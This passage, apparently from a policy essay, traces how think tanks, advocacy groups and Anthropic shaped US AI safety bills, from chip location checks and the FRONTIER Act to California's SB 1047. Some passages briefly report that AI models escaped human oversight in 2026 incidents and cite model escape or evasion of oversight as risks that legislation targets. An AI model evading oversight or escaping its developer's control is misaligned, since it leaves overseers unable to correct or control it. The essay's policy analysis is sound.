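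Politico did not trace any bill to the plan. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing about five months later, which is consistent with the plan having influenced them. But by then Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing in a televised hearing, so they could have come across the idea without a private memo.

Alstott testified publicly that September to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following year, Romney and senators from both parties proposed federal oversight of the most capable models, covering biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. They introduced a bill in December 2024, but it died when that Congress ended weeks later. The hearing has the clearest link to a bill of all RAND's contacts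 with Congress in this period, though Romney heard similar warnings from many other people.

RAND seems to have had more effect on the White House. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's October executive order on AI. Politico cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. It reported that RAND had advanced the order's reporting requirements for the most powerful systems. These required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results.

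An executive order skips most of the steps that stop bills, including sponsorship, markup and votes, so an institute with contacts in the White House can see its idea take effect within months. The next president can revoke the order just as quickly, as Donald Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The same month as Politico's report, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute, to raise concerns about its plans to fund outside research. They complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the money and criticised the quality of some AI safety research. Politico reported that RAND was the expected recipient. RAND had helped shape the order and now stood to receive federal money for related work, so the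 committee had good reason to ask how NIST had chosen it, even without evidence of favouritism.

### Chip location verification

Proposals to check where AI chips are had an easier start in Congress than licensing, which was a new kind of regulation, because they helped enforce a policy that both parties already supported. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through other countries, and the Commerce Department has few officers abroad to check where they end up.

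*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS paper by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed building security features into chips to help enforce such rules. Fist later moved to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Aarne and Asher Brass then worked out the location check in more detail for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If a company says its chips are in Singapore but they are actually in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, they would take at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network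 can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nobody can make it look closer without stealing its key.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House version. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licensed exporters would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with. The department would also study further security features and could require them later.

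The bill shares the papers' aim but includes little of their engineering detail. Brass and Aarne explain how to measure the delay and where to put the servers. The bill requires only that the technique be feasible and appropriate, leaving the choice to the department and the chipmakers. It also specifies details that a technical paper can ignore, such as the deadline, who must report, and which existing export categories define a covered chip.

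Foster was another possible source besides the think tanks. He used to be a particle physicist and could have understood the method without a memo explaining it, and he had announced plans for a similar bill days before Cotton introduced his. Detailed papers would still have made it easier to convince colleagues that the method worked.

Nvidia publicly opposed putting kill switches or backdoors in its chips, but in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with the company's servers. This is good evidence that the think tanks were right about the method. But a smuggler would leave optional software switched off, so the case for a legal requirement remained.

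### Private auditors and SB 813

Most AI safety proposals assign checks to a government agency or a legally required auditor. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary alternative. Ball wrote it as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, and also held posts at the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. He said the views were his alone.

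Ball argued that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He was also sceptical of rules that apply to models above some technical threshold. A threshold set at today's frontier soon covers smaller firms, and many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, which get much of their ability from extra training at the end. He preferred rules for the company as a whole, including its internal practices and everything it builds.

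Under his plan, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers that chose to join one would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In exchange, they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misused their models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to steal someone's savings, for example, the victim would find it harder to win damages from the company. The protection would not apply to civil rights or consumer protection claims.

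The more companies fear lawsuits, the more of them would join. If certification cost $5 million a year, a developer would stay out if it expected misuse claims to cost it $1 million a year, and join if it expected them to cost $20 million. Much of the money it saved by joining would otherwise have gone to victims. The public would benefit only if certification prevented more harm than the lost lawsuits would have deterred. Nobody knows in advance whether it would, which is partly why Ball wanted different approaches to compete.

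Competition could also make auditors lax, since developers may prefer the least demanding one. Ball included safeguards against this, which depend on the government's power to authorise the auditors.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, and sponsored by Fathom, proposed the same exchange. The attorney general would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, and certification by one would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under the original bill, these bodies would certify AI models and applications, whereas Ball wanted oversight of whole companies.

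The paper and the bill appeared within weeks of each other, and Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had described competing private regulators years before, so the paper should not be treated as the source of the bill. Fathom supported both the scholar and the bill, a more direct link than most think tanks have with legislation. SB 813 did not become law in 2025. Ball joined the White House that spring and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so his ideas may have reached more officials through that job than through the California bill.

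### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, Jason Green-Lowe's advocacy group, drafted a model bill for Congress itself and published it in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized its main provisions that spring in his review, *RTFB*. The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, sort AI systems into levels of risk, and provide for monitoring the hardware they run on. It would also establish civil and criminal liability, protect whistleblowers, and give the agency emergency powers to act against an imminent threat.

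As a piece of drafting, this dealt with nearly every question that the House's lawyers ask about a new bill. No member introduced it.

The most likely reason is the bill's scope. A new agency needs money, and several committees would claim authority over it. Chipmakers and cloud companies would probably fight hardware monitoring, and AI developers would probably fight criminal penalties. A member who introduced the whole bill would have had to take on all those opponents at once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report that compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found a similar pattern in the states, where the most demanding bills made little progress and more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

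Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying leads to the same conclusion. A model bill saves an office weeks of work, but only if the office already wanted such a bill. The episode also counts somewhat against Green-Lowe's view that good proposals fail because nobody has worked out the details or promoted them, since his group had done both.

An ambitious model bill can still be useful because legislators can borrow individual clauses from it. A member of Congress who would never create a new agency might take the section on whistleblowers. By late 2026 a bipartisan group in the House was planning a law with emergency powers over dangerous AI models, although nothing connects their plan to the 2024 text.

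### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the main federal safety bill of that year. Both had a long-standing interest in technology, and two more members from each party joined them. They published the 269-page text as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing it.

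Publishing a draft bill makes it easier for people without contacts in Congress to take part. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an online review, reports that the sponsors opened a public inbox for comments. Its writer spent about a week going through every section with Anthropic's Fable model and called the bill the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Until recently, a close reading of a bill that long would have been a job for an institute or a law firm.

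The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish a safety framework. The framework would explain how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also cover how they protect unreleased models from theft, respond to serious incidents and manage the risks of using models inside the company, such as a model evading oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

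For three years, the draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain in force. For example, a state could still stop landlords from screening tenants with a chatbot, but could not tell a developer how to test a model during training. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national standard. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish that from preemption.

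Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already launched ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft focused on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

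On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Its duties increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. In October it was still before Congress, and it will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

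### Anthropic's draft

Meanwhile, Anthropic was giving its own confidential draft to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson first defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The draft let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to petition a federal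 court and prove its case there.

These numbers come from California law and are almost the same as those in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, but there they determine which risks a company must assess and describe. In Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may intervene, and the harm must also be imminent. A threshold that is sensible for risk assessments can be far too high for emergency intervention. California's law counts harm from a single incident. If a court read Anthropic's text the same way, a model could help criminals carry out 100 separate attacks that each did $50 million in damage, $5 billion in total, without meeting the threshold.

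The draft's instructions to judges caused as much anger as the threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that judges would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. They would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

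Calvin's point is strong, though the draft was not quite as one-sided as it sounds, because the department would have had to show a catastrophic risk before a judge weighed the costs. The problem is risks that are unlikely but enormous. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an average loss of $2 billion, and blocking it would cost its developer $500 million. Those figures favour blocking, but a judge who must find the danger imminent, and whose instructions mention only the cost of the order, could easily decide the other way.

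The draft set weaker requirements for evaluators than Anthropic's own framework did. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the company they were checking could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets standards for evaluators and requires them to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Ball had tried to prevent this race to the bottom, and Anthropic had warned about it in June.

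The department also could not set standards later for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could use rulemaking to keep guidance current. Because the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

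Both bills would override frontier safety laws like California's while leaving child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June, that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.

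Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. But he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He also saw the draft as the work of a company that the executive branch had treated capriciously and that now wanted protection. This would explain the court procedure, since a company that fears unfair treatment by officials will want a judge between itself and them. It explains the self-certified evaluators less well, because they would protect Anthropic from scrutiny by anyone.

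### The company's reply

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's framework as a bill, so the company had turned it into one and shared it with a small number of offices already working on these issues (statement quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In Hall and Deardorff's terms, sharing the draft was a subsidy to likely allies.

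He conceded most on preemption. Anthropic would revise the text to make clear states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. But he said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any law that did not limit state or federal regulation, so a bill without preemption might not pass.

Cimino wanted courts to act quickly to block models in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, while guarding against abuse of a substantial power. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He said it was probably time to revisit the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds.

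Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplace safety undermined Cimino's argument. Workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, so it can stop the danger before the employer contests the order. He wanted the government to be able to act first on AI too, because some mistakes with frontier models might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that the government's only source inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen. He took the risk of government abuse seriously, and thought a formal power with quick court review would be better than the improvised pressure officials had already used over Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

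Mowshowitz has the better argument on timing. Anthropic's June framework had included a workable compromise, in which the government could restrict a model immediately but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Either side could accept that more easily than the leaked text.

The company retreated further on 7 December, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He too said that congressional offices had asked for the wording, and he described it as short of a formal bill. That distinction matters little to an aide, who can paste a clause into a member's bill either way. By then Amodei had also published a letter asking the federal government to apply newer proposals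 to all frontier companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### What the advocates asked for

On 16 September, a month before the leak, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, setting out their own minimum for a federal law. They were responding to incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. The signatories included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Citizen, which had helped hold a briefing on AI's present harms in 2023, was now also asking for action on catastrophic risk.

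They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluation before companies deploy a model, even internally, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft met the last demand.

A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to the letter. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check companies' work, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also let states set stricter rules. The table compares the three proposals with the letter.

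| | September letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Government sets binding standards | Companies publish risk frameworks under national rules | Commerce Department cannot set standards | Federal requirements that adapt as AI changes |
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory and independent | Mandatory and licensed | Mandatory but self-certified | Outside check on companies' work |
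| State frontier laws | States can exceed federal rules | Overridden | Overridden | States can exceed federal rules |
| Stage reached | Sent to Senate leaders | Introduced in the House | Revision promised | Outline published, bill text to follow |

The outline is easier to like than a bill because it does not yet define anything. Its emergency power could turn out as broad as advocates hope or as narrow as Anthropic's version, depending on who must prove the danger and to whom. This is about the best time for an institute to propose a clause, because Beyer said in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the three were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders and were coordinating with the relevant committees.

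## California's SB 1047 and its three sponsoring groups

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for severe risks, write safety plans and hire outside auditors. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Committee analyses quote the sponsors' letters and explain the amendments, so the bill's development is much better documented than that of any of the federal bills.

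### Wiener's outline bill

Wiener was interested in AI risk before he had any sponsors for the bill. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told 80,000 Hours, a careers group with roots in effective altruism, that Wiener had learned about the subject from people in San Francisco who were worried about it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a *New York Times* report that Wiener went to a series of "A.I. salons" in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Alexander adds that someone once asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she heard a few months later that the senator had taken it to heart. The rest of Alexander's account comes mostly from anonymous supporters of the bill and gives their side.

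Dean Ball, who later proposed private certification of AI developers, was one of the bill's sharpest critics. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball traces Wiener's ties to effective altruism back to housing policy. Wiener had campaigned to make building easier since at least 2018, and Open Philanthropy was an early funder of that movement. It had given $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021. Wiener may well have known and trusted some effective altruists as a result. But he had his own reasons to work with housing groups because he wanted more housing, so this is weak evidence for Ball's claim that effective altruism had "longstanding influence" over him.

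In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which is an outline legislators use to collect comments before they write the full text. His office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that the bill would make developers of the most advanced models practise "responsible scaling". Each company would tell the state which risks it was testing for, how it would respond to warning signs, and when it would consider adding new capabilities dangerous. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits. The outline also proposed liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on large customers of cloud computing companies, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

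Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Its founder, Paul Christiano, said that clear policies for spotting and responding to early warning signs could remove most of the risk while keeping almost all of the benefits. The central idea of SB 1047 had therefore been published, with a research group's support, before the three sponsors turned it into a full bill.

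### What each sponsor contributed

According to Calvin, Wiener published his outline and then looked for organisations that could help turn it into detailed legislation. Calvin said the three sponsors put "technical meat on the bones".

The Action Fund seems to have supplied much of the technical detail. Calvin said on another podcast that the Center for AI Safety had set up the fund to do more direct policy work, after many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Besides Calvin, its staff included Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst who had been a junior fellow at CSET. Woodside and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke to legislators and helped amend the bill, according to the Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

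The two sides describe the Action Fund's role very differently. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions on what to include. He also told 80,000 Hours that some legislators defer to their staff and outside helpers, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details".

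Both accounts could be true, because a sponsoring group can write most of a bill's sentences while the bill's author decides which ones stay. No public draft shows who wrote which clause. But the 2023 outline already contained most of the bill's main provisions, which counts against the stronger version of Ball's charge.

Economic Security California Action raised a different concern in its 2024 letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller companies need. The group used the letter to promote provisions in early versions of SB 1047 that would have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish uniform prices and would have banned price discrimination.

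Alexander also credits the group with the idea for CalCompute, but Wiener's 2023 announcement attributes it to a Stanford proposal for a National Research Cloud. Economic Security may have been advising Wiener by then, or it may have joined because his outline already included something it wanted. Either way, the bill gained a sponsor whose main concern was concentrated economic power.

Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, did much of the coalition building. Ball says it recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA late in the campaign. He thought many of them simply disliked AI, and some dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Alexander had a similar impression of the union's letter to Newsom, which focused on AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs.

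Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill from the start, as did a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Senator Scott Wiener's office included their endorsements in its February 2024 announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Hendrycks testified for the bill at a judiciary committee hearing on 2 July.

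By April, 38 organisations besides the sponsors had registered their support, most of them AI safety groups and small technology companies. By June the list included the California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The number of registered opponents rose from nine to 19 over the same period. Most opponents were trade associations, including one for suppliers of roadside barricades.

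Alexander says opponents released a poll with a heavily slanted question, and supporters responded with a poll whose neutral wording they had agreed on with people from the other side. Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in the second poll. That result deserves more trust than either side's own polling, though few voters are likely to have known much about the bill before someone described it to them.

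### Where the provisions came from

Most of the bill's ideas predated it. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill used the same compute threshold as President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Calvin described SB 1047 as turning such voluntary commitments into law.

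The table quotes the bill as passed, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and lists the nearest earlier document for each provision.

| Provision | Wording in the final bill | Nearest earlier document |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Biden's executive order, October 2023 |
| Safety protocol | "written and separate safety and security protocol" | "Responsible scaling" plans in SB 294, September 2023 |
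| Shutdown ability | "promptly enact a full shutdown" | Only a loose match: the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training |
| Audits | "perform an independent audit of compliance" | Audits by a reviewing body in SB 294 |
| Reports to the state | "report each artificial intelligence safety incident" | Reports of training runs and test results to the federal government under Biden's order |
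| Whistleblower protection | No "retaliating against an employee for disclosing information" | No clear match: the best-known letter on the subject came later |
| Public computing cluster | "a public cloud computing cluster" | Stanford's National Research Cloud proposal |

The letter in the whistleblower row is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which current and former employees of AI companies published on 2 June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a long quotation from it. The bill already protected whistleblowers in March, so the letter was an argument for the clause but not its source. The match for the shutdown clause is loose because the 2023 letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, while SB 1047 required only that they be able to switch a model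 off.

The bill's central duty required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

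### How the text changed

In March the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model that performed about as well on common benchmarks. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and the Senate committee agreed that the definition was unclear. By June the bill covered only models that crossed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Calvin said Wiener added the cost requirement partly in response to worries about start-ups.

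The new definition was clearer, but models could gradually fall outside the law as computing prices dropped. If a training run just over 10^26 operations cost $120 million and prices then fell by a quarter, the same run would cost $90 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, however dangerous it was. The Assembly committee saw this problem and said the legislature might have to lower the cost threshold later.

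A dispute over exemptions ended badly for the trade associations. The March text exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model. The associations called this a "perpetual catch-22", since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Senate committee replied that they had misread the bill, because a developer that could not rule out danger could still train its model with safeguards. The Assembly committee also found the exemption confusing, and saw little sense in exempting any model this large. It removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have to do risk assessments.

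The Assembly committee strengthened the bill in other ways. The earlier text excluded harms that could have been caused about as easily without the model. The committee pointed out that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a developer avoid most duties by copying its own model onto different hardware.

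The most important of these changes made audits compulsory. Earlier versions only recommended outside audits "as appropriate". In April the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 pause letter, asked for either state audits or compulsory independent ones, arguing that big companies "should not be grading their own homework". The committee's June text would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, but the final bill required annual audits starting in 2026. The institute also wanted to remove the $500 million damage threshold, but Wiener kept it.

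The bill then lost several provisions in August. The biggest loss was the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have issued guidance, reviewed companies' reports and accredited auditors. Anthropic had doubted that California could run such a regulator well. Calvin thought Anthropic had a fair point about the difficulty of finding the money and technical talent, and said the state's large budget deficit was another reason to drop the office. Reports would now go to the attorney general, whose staff had no special knowledge of AI. A smaller board and an existing state agency would update the compute threshold.

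Wiener also removed a requirement that companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The June version required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill required only reasonable care, which was easier to meet because a company could do everything a careful developer would do and still be unable to give that assurance.

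Calvin said Anthropic had been neutral and had offered to support the bill in return for amendments. He said Wiener had made a good share of the changes Anthropic wanted, some in a different form. Alexander counts Anthropic among the bill's eventual supporters.

Economic Security California seems to have lost the most in the amendments. The official summary of the final bill doesn't mention price rules, so Wiener had probably dropped them. The bill kept CalCompute only as a plan, which a consortium would draw up if the legislature later provided the money. The group still urged Newsom to sign the bill. Calvin thought the amendments had improved it overall, though he acknowledged that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licensing or government testing.

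### Start-ups, open models and speculative harms

Opponents kept arguing that the bill would hurt start-ups. In February the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had warned more broadly in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill would needlessly hold back American innovation. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said AI business would be "too risky in California" under the bill. Some critics said it would send founders to prison.

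The prison claim was wrong because the perjury rule applied only to deliberate lies by companies that had spent over $100 million on a model. Wiener removed the rule anyway. Calvin estimated that compliance would add less than 10% to the cost of training. At 5%, the developer of a $100 million model would pay $5 million, which it could afford. He also doubted that companies would leave California, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. To avoid the bill, Meta would have had to move its headquarters and stop selling its models in the state.

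The critics had a stronger argument about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. The duty of reasonable care extended to what other people did with a modified model, and Ball predicted that this would lead to the "gradual death" of the most capable open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, and Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she opposed the bill. Li was mistaken about the shutdown requirement, which covered only copies that the developer controlled.

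Calvin gave the example of a future Meta model that testing shows is good at attacking critical infrastructure. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and publishes it, and someone cheaply removes the safeguard and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should bear some responsibility because it could have foreseen this. He pointed out that closed models also have unreliable safeguards, but their developers can at least withdraw them.

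The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of every modified model this duty covered. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. OpenAI says that further training on 50 to 100 examples can start to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated this at about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of the original amount. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone else had trained it with a further 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of the compute threshold.

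The final bill kept that figure and added a condition that the extra training cost more than $10 million, so the original developer would have been responsible for almost every modification. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models. Ball was right about that risk, but "gradual death" was too strong, because the bill would not have covered open models that cost less than $100 million to train, and those would have kept improving. Advocates of open models disagreed about the bill. Calvin named the programmer Jeremy Howard as an opponent he respected, while Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the bill reasonable.

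Other opponents rejected the bill's premise. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill forced developers to "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". The Senate committee replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Their signatures made the worry respectable but are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

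Calvin gave a more modest reply, telling KQED that people didn't have to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support the bill, because AI could also help hackers or foreign states take down critical infrastructure. He also argued that liability suits an uncertain risk, since a company pays nothing if the harm never happens. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that testing costs money even if the danger is imaginary. Calvin compared this cost to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The comparison works only if disaster is likely enough to justify the premium, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was.

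Many opponents, including Pelosi, wanted the federal government to act instead. Calvin said he would prefer a federal law too, but Congress had still not passed even a data privacy law. Wiener said of the pushback, "In the tech sector, there are people who just don't want any regulation," according to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024).

### Gray Swan and the sponsors' interests

Critics also questioned the sponsors' motives. The Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and some of the bill's other supporters had money from Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Fortune (2024) reported that when someone posted a list of them, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." The funding mostly shows that people who worry about AI catastrophes had funded a group that wanted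 to prevent them.

A more serious charge came in July 2024, when the technology news site Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that had just launched publicly. The site argued that he could profit from a market he was helping to create, because the bill required audits and Gray Swan sold tools for testing models.

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, which check whether a company did what it said it would, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need test results, which a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could produce. It also pointed out that Hendrycks called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

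On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it was not an audit company, that it took no position on the bill and that its business model did not depend on it. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Alexander values that stake at about $20 million.

The charge about audits was weaker than it looked. The version of the bill that the sponsors first backed did not require audits, and the Assembly committee made them compulsory only in June, two months after the Future of Life Institute asked for this. Pirate Wires had a stronger case about testing. The bill had required developers to test their models from the start, which would have increased demand for testing tools. Hendrycks campaigned for the bill while he owned part of Gray Swan, which sold such tools, and he testified two weeks before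 the company's launch. Nobody has shown that he shaped a clause to benefit Gray Swan, and his giving up $20 million makes greed an unlikely motive. But he should have sold his stake before he started campaigning, and his delay gave opponents an easy way to discredit the bill.

Some opponents had financial interests as well. Li had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that led the public campaign against the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which also counts against the theory that it was a plot to protect big developers from competition. Elon Musk supported it, and the bill would have covered his company xAI. Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, and Alexander suspects that he played a large part in Musk's endorsement.

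### The votes and the veto

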